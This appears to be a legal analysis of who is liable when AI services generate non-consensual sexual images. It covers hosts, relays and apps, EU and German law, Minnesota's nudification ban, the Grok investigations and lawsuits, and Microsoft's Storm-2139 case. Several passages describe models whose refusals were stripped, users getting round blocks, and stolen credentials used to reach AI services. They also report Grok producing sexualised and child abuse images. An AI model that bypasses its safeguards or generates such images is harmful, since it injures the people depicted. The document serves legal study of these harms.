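An app that hides its suppliers looks more like Google. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a ruling by the higher regional court in Hamm, which held a medical practice responsible for false statements by its website's chatbot and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not yet final in June, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The case is about misleading consumers, but an appeal could produce the first guidance from Germany's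 top civil court on who is legally treated as making a chatbot's statements.

### File hosts and advertisements in the Court of Justice

The EU's highest court has not yet decided whether a model's output can qualify for an exemption. Its closest cases concern content that users uploaded.

YouTube and Cyando combined claims over music on YouTube and publications on Uploaded, Cyando's file-hosting service. The publisher Elsevier said that 90 to 96% of the files on Uploaded were illegal, while Cyando said that copyright-protected material made up 1.1% of the files people opened. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that such a platform does not infringe copyright merely because it knows in general terms that its users do. It infringes if it ignores a specific warning, provides tools specifically intended for illegal sharing, or knowingly promotes such sharing, for example through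 a business model that encourages it. A platform can also infringe if it should know of widespread infringement and fails to take the precautions of a reasonably diligent operator.

IPPT (2021) summarises the test for losing the hosting exemption as knowledge of specific illegal acts. This helps a repository that knows only that some people misuse uncensored models, but it helps the image host much less. The Court stressed that neither YouTube nor Cyando created the content on its platform, whereas the image host created the content it hosts.

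The Russmedia judgment of 2 December 2025 is a more serious threat to intermediaries. In 2018, somebody posted an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The marketplace removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court reversed the award because the marketplace was only a host. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), the marketplace was a "controller" of her data, a party responsible under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for how and why it processes personal data. It should have identified advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them and checked that the advertiser was the person shown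 or had her explicit consent. The hosting exemption did not relieve it of these duties.

Lawyers disagree about how widely the Russmedia judgment applies, as Woods (2025) notes. Taylor Wessing (2025) reads it as covering marketplaces that process personal data in users' content for their own commercial purposes, and as ruling out the Digital Services Act's exemptions too. A comment on LexBlog calls for a narrower reading, because Russmedia's terms gave it wide freedom to exploit the advertisements for its own business.

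Even on the narrow reading, an app that publishes its customers' pictures and reserves the right to use them in its marketing has a problem. The fact that its nudes are fake should not help the app, because the advertisement was false too. The host can argue that it publishes nothing and only processes data on the relay's instructions. But it chose the model and decided to run it without refusals, and Reed and colleagues argue that a controller's decision to use an AI system is a decision about how and why to process data.

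The Minnesota woman also has a European claim under data protection law. The GDPR covers a Dutch company's processing even when the servers are in Virginia, and it protects people wherever they live. She can seek compensation for distress without proving a financial loss.

### Criminal liability in Germany

If the app's users make sexual images of children, the people running the services could face prosecution. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) asked two Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors and two legal scholars to apply German law to hypothetical cases. The two pairs worked separately and then resolved their disagreements.

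They concluded that the user commits the main offence. The person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding it, but only if they acted with intent, not mere carelessness. Intent includes conditional intent, which means recognising that a crime may well result and accepting that risk. German criminal law punishes people, not companies, so the defendant would typically be a director.

When a stranger has altered a model, the study assigns the main risk to the last person who modified it, because the original developer is further from the user's crime. Anyone who then runs the model as a service is also responsible for that contribution. Modern safeguards can reduce the risk of abuse to a level that criminal law tolerates, while having none may suggest that the operator accepted that risk. The safeguards must be up to date when the user downloads the weights or, for a hosted model, at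 every request. This weakens the Dutch host's position, because it deliberately runs a model without refusals and could add a filter at any time.

Moving abroad offers little protection. German law treats aiding a crime as taking place both where the helper acts and where the user commits the crime. For child abuse imagery, the study finds that German authorities can prosecute even when the crime took place entirely abroad and involved no Germans, though they would still have to get hold of the defendant.

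Terms of use that forbid abuse imagery don't protect the operator either. The study even suggests that a prosecutor could use the ban as evidence that the operator foresaw the crime and accepted it. The ban does show foresight, but forbidding something normally suggests that one doesn't accept it, so the argument is convincing only if the operator never enforced the ban.

A prosecution of this kind would be new. The team knew of no pending criminal case against a generative AI provider, and other German lawyers may disagree with its reading of the law. It cites a 1998 case in which a court gave the head of CompuServe's German business a two-year suspended sentence because customers could reach abuse imagery through the company's internet service. A higher court overturned the conviction the next year. The women in the example are adults, so this offence does not cover their pictures.

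### The new Product Liability Directive

A new EU directive makes it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective software that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules continue to apply to older products.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a breach of the AI Act's new ban on nudification would help the injured person prove a defect.

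The main obstacle is that the directive covers only certain kinds of damage: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data. An invasion of privacy is not enough by itself. A German woman could have a claim if she develops a diagnosed anxiety disorder after seeing the pictures, but not if she is only humiliated and angry. If she can prove the rest of her claim, the Englishman's part in the harm does not reduce what the maker owes her.

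Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker develops or supplies it outside any commercial activity. This would protect a hobbyist who removes a model's refusals and gives away the result, but it does not protect a company that builds the free model into a paid service. The Dutch host would therefore be liable for defects in the version it chose. Developers of open-weight models might not qualify either, because the exemption depends on people being free to use and modify the software, and many model licences forbid certain uses. A developer that prohibits sexual deepfakes may therefore weaken its claim to the exemption.

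If the maker is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, she can claim against a company that stores and ships the product, and sometimes against a distributor or online marketplace that does not identify its supplier in time. These rules fit physical goods better than online services. An app that sells from the Seychelles directly to German customers may have no importer or representative, and no company stores or ships it.

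### Asato's case in London

When Britain left the EU, it kept the three exemptions in its 2002 regulations, but the EU's ban on general monitoring duties no longer binds Parliament. English courts need not follow Russmedia or the Munich ruling, though they may consider them.

In the leading British case, Asato v. SpaceX Super Intelligence, the MP Jess Asato is suing xAI under its latest name. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), a Reuters report, sets out both sides. Asato claims misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. She alleges that xAI designed and trained Grok in a way that enabled users to make sexualised pictures of her and a video in which she is "being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault".

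In its defence, dated 29 October, xAI says it removed the video and other images that broke its terms. It argues that sensible viewers would recognise the images it left up as fictitious and implausible, so Asato could have no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. It denies breaching data protection law, partly because it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". Asato replied in a public statement that the company admits it rewrote users' requests to add graphic details, found images of her online and published the results from an account it controls.

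The privacy argument is reasonable for a crude fantasy picture. English courts have allowed privacy claims over false information, but an image that nobody could believe reveals nothing, true or false. The privacy argument would not help the host in the example, whose 80 images are realistic. The argument about prompts looks weak if xAI did rewrite them. Even if it didn't, a company can decide how and why it processes a woman's photographs without writing each request, as the marketplace in Russmedia did.

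xAI also opposes the order that Asato wants against Grok, which would require permanent technical measures. Such an order would be much harder to apply to downloadable weights, because no company controls every copy.

### Chatbots and relays under the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act gives Ofcom powers over services, but it does not let the women sue for a breach of its duties. As Parliament passed it in 2023, the Act covers services on which users can encounter one another's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. Grok's replies on X fall under the Act because other users can see them. So do apps with a shared gallery and chatbots that search the web. A private chatbot that does not search the web is mostly outside the Act.

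Sexual pictures are an exception because the rules on pornography cover images that a service generates in response to a prompt, even if only the person who asked for them can see them. The app in the example must therefore use effective age checks for its British customers. The checks keep children from seeing the pictures but don't protect the women in them.

A relay that only passes requests between companies is unlikely to fall into any of these groups, but it could if it also runs a public website where people generate pornography or share results. In February 2026, the British government announced that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots, so operators should check the law's current wording before relying on this gap. Where the duties apply, Reed and colleagues class them as duties to use care and skill in finding and reducing risks, so a single unlawful picture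 doesn't prove a breach.

### The Grok investigations

Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January 2026. It is examining whether X assessed the risk of illegal images, took steps to keep users from seeing them, and removed them quickly. The next month, Ofcom said it could not investigate how the separate Grok app created illegal images, because of the way the Act treats chatbots.

The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced the EU's own case, opened two weeks after Ofcom's. The Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, including the spread of sexual deepfakes. X also had to send the Commission a special risk report before launching features that could greatly change those risks. On 20 November, Claims Journal still described Grok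 as under investigation in several countries. The Digital Services Act sets no deadline for the Commission, whose previous case against X took two years to produce a first fine, of €120 million.

The Commission can decide the Grok case without settling whether the pictures were X's own content or its users', because the duties to manage risk apply either way. Those duties cover only platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large. The Dutch host is far smaller than that, and the Dutch regulator would supervise it.

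## Complying with laws that forbid the service itself

In most of the claims so far, the women have to connect the host to the Englishman's wrongdoing or show that the host was careless. Minnesota and the European Union have each passed a law that puts the duty directly on whoever offers the tool. A company can break such a law just by running a service that makes sexual images of real people, without anyone having to prove that it deliberately helped a particular user.

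Minnesota's law was the first of its kind in the United States, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* (2026). Earlier state laws mostly punished the people who made or shared the images, who are often hard to find. More than half of victims do not know who made the images, according to material given to lawmakers and cited in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Sixteen nudification websites had 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, and suing those websites is much easier than suing their visitors.

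Three women told lawmakers about a trusted friend who had made sexual images of them and dozens of others. One of them, Megan Hurley, missed two months of work and went into debt. The bill passed with one vote against it.

### Minnesota's ban, clause by clause

*Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* added section 325E.91 to Minnesota's statutes. Under that section, to "nudify" a picture is to alter or generate it so that it shows an intimate part that the original picture of an identifiable person did not show. The result must be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that person.

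The law takes its definition of "intimate part" from the state's criminal code, which includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast, so a picture can break the law without showing anyone naked. Minnesota's lawyers accept this in their brief. They write that a photograph of a swimmer in a Speedo is allowed, but that a tool may not alter a photograph of a fully clothed person to show him in one. On that reading, the ban would cover many of the bikini pictures that Grok made in January, but it applies only to claims arising on or after 1 August 2026.

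The definition does not mention consent, so the service breaks the law by providing a nude image even to a woman who uploads her own photograph and asks for one. The state responds that she can take a nude photograph instead.

The duty applies to any person who "owns or controls" a website, application, software, program or other service. The word "controls" matters for a host that rents its machines, because the host runs the service without owning the hardware.

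That person must not "allow a user to access, download, or use" the service to nudify an image, or nudify one on the user's behalf. The clause does not require that the owner know about the request. It also covers a general image service that customers mostly use for lawful purposes, such as making birthday cards. This differs greatly from the Cox ruling on copyright, under which a substantial lawful use usually protects the supplier.

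The law is less clear when a company blocks these requests and a user gets round the block. The company could argue that it did not "allow" the use in the ordinary sense of the word, just as a barman who checks identity cards does not "allow" a teenager with a convincing fake to drink. But the statute contains no defence for reasonable safeguards, and xAI reads it as imposing liability regardless of fault.

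The ban exempts services that require the user to direct the output through a "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment". Minnesota says this leaves people free to use Photoshop. Painting a realistic body onto a photograph takes that kind of skill, but typing "remove her dress" does not. Photoshop can also fill in part of a picture from a typed request, so the exemption presumably depends on which feature the user chose. It also depends on what the service requires, so a user's work on a long prompt does not make the service exempt if a short prompt would have worked.

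A separate clause forbids anyone from advertising or promoting a nudification service, including people who own no part of it, such as influencers paid to recommend it.

The person shown in the image can sue for up to three times her actual losses, including mental anguish, and for punitive damages, legal costs and a court order. This removes an obstacle she would face under many states' product liability law. If she proved $30,000 of lost pay and distress, she could recover up to $90,000 before any punitive damages. The attorney general can separately seek up to $500,000 "for each unlawful access, download, or use". That money goes into an account for crime victims, not to her, according to *Act Summary* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), written for the state's House of Representatives.

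Finally, the statute leaves Section 230 as it is.

### Which companies in the chain it covers

The clause about nudifying "on behalf of a user" fits the Dutch host well, because its machines altered the photographs. The host can reply that it acted for the relay, its direct customer, and had no dealings with the Englishman, but that argument seems weak because the relay is also a user. The app company has an even weaker argument, because it owns the application he used.

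The relay also controls a service, and his requests passed through it, so the clause probably covers the relay too. The relay's best defence is Section 230, which the host probably cannot use. The clause could therefore bind both companies, but only the host could be made to pay.

It is less clear whether the law covers the repository. The word "download" suggests that lawmakers meant to include sites that distribute tools for use elsewhere, and people do download the altered weights from a website the repository controls. But the law applies only if the repository allows the download "to nudify" an image. Most people who download a general model without refusals may want it for something else, and the repository cannot tell which of them will use it to nudify images.

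The repository might also claim the exemption for technical skill, since running weights at home takes some expertise. This argument is weak because the definition concerns skill in directing the output, and once somebody has installed the model, a short sentence is enough to produce the picture. Section 230 is again the better defence, but it would help much less if the repository wrote a page recommending a model for undressing people, since that text would be its own and the ban on promotion covers it.

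### xAI's free-speech challenge

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect. It argues that the whole law violates the First Amendment. That is an ambitious claim. Under Moody v. NetChoice (2024), a company that attacks an entire statute on free-speech grounds must show that its unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. Minnesota can point to plenty of legitimate ones, starting with sexual images of children.

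Judges are strictest with laws that restrict speech because of its content. The state must show that such a law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass this test. A law that restricts speech only incidentally need only serve a substantial interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

xAI argues that the ban regulates content, because a picture's legality depends on what it shows. Minnesota responds that the ban regulates what a tool can do. Its brief cites a federal appeals court, which held that selling devices to break copy protection is no more speech than selling lock picks to people who break into bookshops.

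xAI has the better argument here. Nobody can apply the ban without looking at the picture, and a tool that adds a hat is legal while one that adds a bare chest is not. Losing this point would not necessarily lose Minnesota the case, however. The state's 2020 victory over its ban on sharing private sexual images came under the strict test.

But that older law covers only images shared without consent, by someone who knew or should have known that consent was missing. The new law has neither condition, which is probably xAI's strongest argument. Minnesota's reply on consent is that adults can simply photograph themselves. That gives them another way to get a similar picture, but it does not explain why the state needs to forbid this one.

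Smith v. California (1959) is a difficult precedent for a ban with no knowledge requirement. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking an obscene book even if they did not know what was in it. The Court feared that shops would stock only the books they had inspected. An image service facing $500,000 per picture might similarly block swimwear, medical illustrations and much else. In its brief, Minnesota does not deny that the ban lacks a knowledge requirement, but argues that xAI knows what users do, since by the company's own figures it suspended 50,000 accounts in 2026 and sent over 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

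That is a fair answer to xAI but not to a small service with no such record. A better answer is that an image service, unlike a bookseller, makes the picture itself and can use software to check every picture before the customer sees it.

xAI and Minnesota also disagree about satire. xAI's example is an image that turns a male politician into a shirtless strongman. Minnesota answers that a satirist could make the image in Photoshop, and also that the ban exempts parody because nobody would believe it. If the second answer were right, Minnesota would not need the first. The statute's test is whether people would believe that the body part belongs to the politician, and they might believe the chest is his even if they see that the scene is a joke.

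xAI says that Minnesota could rely on less restrictive laws, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the state's own deepfake statute. Minnesota replies that these mostly deal with pictures after they exist, whereas a woman's privacy and dignity suffer as soon as the tool makes one. It compares them to setting out buckets in a flooding room without fixing the leak.

The state also argues that xAI cannot assert its users' speech rights, because it bans them from nudifying real people and has sued some who allegedly did. It is odd for a company to defend its customers' right to make pictures it forbids. But courts relax the rules on who can bring a claim when a law threatens many other people's speech, so the state's argument may not be enough to end the case.

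In August the US Justice Department took xAI's side. In its filing, the department largely supports the free-speech arguments and relies on an executive order by President Trump aimed at restricting state AI laws, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and the judges can reject the department's reading of the First Amendment.

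### The appeals court's hold on Minnesota's law

Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI an emergency order on 31 July. On 4 September he also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement while the case continued. A company asking for one must show that it will otherwise suffer harm that a later victory could not repair. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), Frank noted that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, and he doubted that a company that really feared such harm would have waited that long.

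The judge did not decide whether the law is constitutional, calling those issues "complex" and leaving them for later, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). By then xAI had changed Grok's image tools for users in Minnesota, according to eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*.

xAI appealed the same day and did better. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, put the law on hold during the appeal, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

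The Eighth Circuit normally suspends a state statute only if the challenger is likely to win, so the order suggests that its judges take xAI's arguments seriously. It is impossible to tell which arguments, or whether the judges mainly disagreed with Frank about the delay.

The order may not protect the Dutch host. xAI had asked Frank to stop Minnesota from enforcing the law against xAI, according to AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. In Trump v. CASA (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally may not block a policy for people who are not part of the lawsuit. The women are not part of the xAI lawsuit either, so they can probably still sue the host under the statute, and the host would have to make its own First Amendment argument. If the law survives, it is unsettled whether Minnesota could seek penalties for pictures made during the pause.

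The appeal was still pending on 4 November, when Kosseff (2026) wrote in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* that it may settle what state of mind a state must prove before it can hold an AI company liable. An answer would matter well beyond nudification because it could decide whether legislatures may impose this kind of duty on AI services at all, or only on companies that knew what their users were doing.

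### The European ban

The EU's ban, in Article 5 of the AI Act, the list of forbidden practices, began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers child sexual abuse material and sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent. Unlike Minnesota's law, it therefore does not forbid a service that adults use on pictures of themselves.

The main duty falls on the provider, which the Act defines as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A provider breaks the ban if making this material is the system's intended purpose. That purpose depends partly on the provider's instructions, advertising and public statements. An app advertised with the words "undress anyone" has that purpose even if its terms forbid such material.

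The other part of the ban can apply to providers of general systems. It applies when such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result of the system and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The Dutch host could hardly claim that it did not foresee sexual images of real people. It chose a model without refusals, and after January 2026 everyone in the business knew what some users would ask for. "Reproducible" presumably excludes a result that nobody can obtain again. A regulator can test this by repeating the request, and 80 pictures for one customer are good evidence that the output is reproducible.

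The host's compliance then depends on its safeguards, but it does not have to restore every refusal that the modifier removed. It could keep a model that writes violent novels and discusses drugs, and add a filter that blocks sexual edits of photographs of real people. Consent would be hard to detect with a filter, so a cautious host would block all such edits unless it had a reliable way to verify consent.

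A ban in the terms of service is a poor safeguard by itself because it does not stop the model from generating the image. A filter that is easy to bypass is not much better. A provider with results like Grok's in October would struggle to argue that its safeguards are adequate.

The European Commission's general guidelines on prohibited practices take a similar approach, although they date from February 2025, before this ban existed. They call for providers to build in effective and verifiable measures against foreseeable misuse, as far as is feasible and proportionate, and to exclude prohibited uses in their terms. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they suggest that a host should keep records of how it tested its filter, because it can verify little without them.

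A separate rule applies to deployers, meaning businesses and public bodies that use an AI system in their work. They may not use a system to make this material, whatever safeguards the provider installed. A marketing agency that did so with the host's model would be in breach. The Englishman probably isn't, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. His conduct is a matter for national criminal law.

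#### Published weights

Article 5 regulates AI systems, and under the Act's preamble a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. A person who uploads only weights therefore has a reasonable argument that the ban does not apply. That argument fails if they publish the weights with a working program or run a public demonstration on a web page.

The Act exempts much free and open-source AI, but not anything that Article 5 forbids.

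Developers who publish complete open systems can't stop people who download them from removing the safeguards. Regulators seem more likely to judge whether safeguards are "adequate" by what the developer did before release, such as removing sexual images from the training data and testing how easily the refusals can be removed. If "adequate" safeguards had to be impossible to remove, nobody could lawfully publish a capable open image system in Europe. Someone who removes the safeguards and offers the result as a system also becomes a provider, and one who removed them deliberately.

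### Calculating the maximum penalties

Suppose the Englishman made his 80 images after 1 August, each with a separate request, and a court applied Minnesota's law to all of them. The ceiling for the host is then

80 × $500,000 = $40 million,

which is about twice its annual turnover. The relay and the app could each face the same ceiling for the same pictures.

The number of uses is open to argument. If he got four pictures from each request, he may have used the service only 20 times, which would cap the penalty at $10 million. Some of the women live in Germany, and Minnesota would struggle to justify penalties for pictures of them that an Englishman made through a Dutch company. If he made 80 separate requests and 50 concerned women in Minnesota, the cap would be $25 million. Minnesota could try to raise the figure by counting his visits to the service as well as his requests.

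The EU caps the fine per company, however many pictures are involved. For most companies the cap is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. If the host qualifies as one of these, its cap is €1.4 million, which is 7% of its €20 million turnover.

The host probably counts as a small or medium-sized company under the EU's definition, which covers companies with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. But the calculation can include the staff and revenue of a company's owners. If the host belonged to a large technology group, its ceiling on fines would be €35 million, 25 times as much. Britain's Online Safety Act, by contrast, is harshest on small services, because its ceiling is at least £18 million whatever a service's size.

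None of these figures predicts what the host would pay. By the New York Times's count, Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. At $500,000 each, the penalty under Minnesota's formula would be $900 billion, which no court would award. The US Constitution forbids excessive fines, and judges setting civil penalties normally consider how serious and deliberate the conduct was. European authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether the company intended it and what the company did to limit the harm.

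Forecasting what the host would actually pay requires estimating the chances that a regulator acts, wins and can collect. Dutch courts are unlikely to collect a penalty for an American state. San Francisco's case against the nudification sites had produced one settlement by June 2025, for $100,000.

The ceilings still affect how companies behave. A host facing even a small chance of a $40 million claim may settle or stop serving customers in Minnesota. xAI told the court that it would suspend features there because it feared fines. The European figure is far smaller, but it is the more realistic threat to the Dutch host because the regulator is in the same country.

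### California, Texas and Britain

MultiState notes that California and Texas have also passed laws aimed at the operators of nudification services. California's law, unlike Minnesota's, focuses on services whose primary purpose is making sexual deepfakes. A company that supplies what such a service needs to run can also become liable if it receives evidence of what the service does and fails to cut it off within 30 days. A relay or host with a general model might therefore face little risk in California until someone sends it evidence about a particular customer, whereas Minnesota's law exposes it to liability from the first image.

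The British government announced in January 2026 that it would criminalise supplying tools designed to create intimate images without consent. An offence limited to such tools would apply more easily to an app with an "undress" button than to the host's general model. In England, it has also been a crime since February 2026 to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, so the Englishman could be prosecuted even if he never shared any of his 80 pictures.

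## Dividing responsibility between a model's operator, a relay and an app

A law like Minnesota's, or an ordinary claim for negligence or invasion of privacy, can make the host, the relay and the app all liable for the same 80 images. Each company will then blame the other two. A court will look at what each one did to the request and at how the relay got access to the model.

In the example, the Texas relay is a paying customer, and the Dutch host knows that it resells. But the host might have banned resale, or the relay might be using login details stolen from another customer. The companies' legal positions would differ greatly between these cases, even though the Englishman would see the same app and get the same pictures.

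### How the relay gets its access

The host has no grounds to sue an authorised relay that keeps to its contract. The women can sue both companies, but their evidence is split between the host, the relay and the app. The host has the prompts and pictures, filed under the relay's account. The relay's records show which app sent each request, and only the app's records show which customer typed it. To connect one picture with the Englishman, the women's lawyers may need records from all three, and the Seychelles company is the least likely to provide them.

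If the relay resells in breach of the host's terms, the host can sue it for breach of contract and close its account. The women can't sue over the breach because they were not parties to the contract, but it may help them prove fault. If the terms warned the relay about sexual images of real people, the relay can hardly claim it was unaware of the risk.

The host will argue that it never agreed to serve the app's customers. That argument is reasonable if the host looked for resellers and closed the accounts it found, but weak if it kept billing a single account that sent thousands of strangers' photographs a day.

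If the relay uses stolen credentials, the host and the customer they were stolen from can both sue it, and a prosecutor can charge the people who run it. The host's logs will show the innocent customer's name, so the women may accuse that customer first. The relay's operators could show that the customer was not involved, but they have good reason to keep no records.

The theft does not necessarily excuse the host. A host that blocked sexual images could argue that a thief had overcome its precautions. But the Dutch host sold the same pictures to anyone who paid, so the theft does little to explain why its machines would make them.

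### The Tennessee teenagers' case

On 16 March 2026, three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in the federal court in San José. Their case is separate from the women's class action in the same court and depends much more directly on the role of a middleman.

*Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed by the plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser, describes a man who turned ordinary photographs of girls, including one from a school dance, into sexual images. One of the girls, who had trusted him, found out in December 2025, when an anonymous Instagram user sent her some of the files and a link to others showing at least 18 more girls. Police arrested the man later that month. He had traded the images online for sexual material of other children.

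Police told one girl's mother that he had used xAI's technology through an app on his phone. The complaint does not name the app, but it alleges that the app had bought access to Grok and that xAI's own servers produced the images. It makes these allegations "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for facts they expect to prove but do not know first-hand. The plaintiffs reason that xAI had not released the model, so nobody else could have run it. They call the app a "cut-out or middleman" that let xAI profit from such images while shielding itself from liability.

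This account does not establish how the man's app reached Grok in 2025. To show that xAI sells access to other companies' apps, the plaintiffs cite its announcement of an image API on 28 January 2026, which listed five customers, but the man had been arrested about a month earlier. The app may have had an earlier agreement with xAI, or it may have gone through a relay that was breaking xAI's terms or using someone else's credentials. If it used such a relay, the claim that xAI used the app as a front would be much weaker. xAI's account records should show which happened, and the plaintiffs can demand them if the case reaches discovery.

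#### The claims

The complaint has 13 counts. Three rely on Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of certain child abuse crimes sue for damages. In these, the plaintiffs accuse xAI of producing the images to distribute them, possessing them on its servers, and distributing them. In another count, they accuse xAI of profiting from sex trafficking. The rest are state-law claims, including misuse of the girls' likenesses, unfair competition, defective design, negligence and public nuisance.

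Masha's Law lets a victim claim $150,000 without proving the amount of her loss. That comes to $450,000 for the three original plaintiffs. They want to represent a class they estimate at thousands of people or more, and every thousand members would add $150 million.

The plaintiffs' central allegation is that the photographs were lawful when they reached xAI's servers and became unlawful there. If they can prove this, xAI will find it hard to argue that the images are someone else's content. Miller (2026) singled out the case for this reason in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits of Section 230*, published the day after the plaintiffs filed it.

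Knowledge will be harder for the plaintiffs to prove. All three crimes behind the Masha's Law claims require it. The man made these images between July and December 2025, mostly before the scandal over Grok's public replies, so the plaintiffs will need evidence of what xAI knew before then. They rely partly on its marketing of "spicy" content, which shows that xAI expected sexual pictures but not that it knew of sexual pictures of children.

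The design claim has a different weakness. The complaint describes Grok as a product xAI sells through Apple's and Google's app stores, but these plaintiffs were harmed through another company's app. They may have to treat Grok as a component of that app, as the plaintiff in Garcia did with Google's technology.

#### The amended complaint and xAI's position

In July the plaintiffs' lawyers added the cases of two more girls, one from Wyoming and one from Wisconsin (Michigan Public, 2026). Both abusers had used Grok, so the suit now covers people who used xAI's own product as well as the man who went through an app. The Wyoming plaintiff's stepfather made about 7,000 images from a photograph of her at age 11. The suit alleges that he chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other models, according to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*. If proven, this would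 help answer the argument that he would have made the images anyway, although he could also have used a downloadable model.

The lawyers also sued Stability AI, which developed the open-weight image models known as Stable Diffusion. According to Lieff Cabraser's announcement, they accuse the company of training early versions on a dataset that contained child abuse images and later removing safeguards that users disliked. The proposed class against Stability AI consists of people harmed through apps that others built on its models. One court may therefore have to compare the responsibility of a company that ran the requests with that of a company that published model weights but handled no requests.

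Neither company answered CyberScoop's questions, and no judge appears to have ruled yet on whether the claims can go ahead. In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child abuse images, which suggests it will blame the user in this case too. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what Grok makes*, points out that xAI was meanwhile defending suits that put the responsibility on the company. A user and a company can both be legally liable for the same image, so xAI's suit does not help it much against the Tennessee plaintiffs. They can agree that the user was guilty and still argue that xAI shares responsibility for generating the images.

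### Why running the computation may matter more than the brand

The plaintiffs are suing xAI but not the owner of the app the man used, although by their own account xAI did not design, name or sell the app.

One reason is that the criminal statutes describe acts, such as producing an image or sending it to someone, and those acts happened on the machines that ran the model, before the app had a picture. For the same reason, the operator has the weakest claim to Section 230 and to the European exemptions. The operator can also check every picture before anyone sees it, while the owner of a brand can check only afterwards. An app can change its name quickly, but the company behind a large model usually has an address and money.

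Running the computation means controlling the model, not owning the hardware. The Dutch host rents its servers in Virginia from a company that supplies electricity and processors to many customers and has no control over which model they run. That company is therefore closer to the internet provider in Cox than to the host.

The app still bears considerable responsibility because it decides whom to sell to and what to promise them. Claims about advertising therefore fit the app better than the operator. The app may also know more, since a woman's complaint may reach it while the operator has only a log entry. Where a claim requires knowledge, the app could be easier to hold liable, if the claimant can find it.

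### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a group that allegedly resold access to the company's AI service without permission. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. Two months later it named four of them, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the network into creators, providers and users. Creators developed the tools. Providers adapted them and supplied them to customers, often with several levels of service at different prices. Users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. The network gained access to the AI services with stolen credentials belonging to Microsoft's customers.

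The claims in Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) are mostly about the company's computers. Microsoft relies on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and on the copyright rule against breaking technical protections. It also sued under trademark law, the federal racketeering statute, and Virginia's rules on interfering with other people's property and contracts.

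Because these claims concern the break-in, Microsoft does not have to prove that any picture was unlawful. Three of the seven users it sued had apparently made nothing that its terms forbid. A victory for Microsoft would not compensate the celebrities, who are not parties to the case and would have to bring their own claims.

Microsoft argued that a Virginia court could hear the case partly because the group used web addresses ending in .org and .net, whose registries are in Reston, Virginia. That connection is weak on its own, because accepting it would let Virginia courts hear disputes about a large share of the world's websites. Microsoft also relied on a server in Virginia and, as a fallback, on the defendants' dealings with the United States as a whole.

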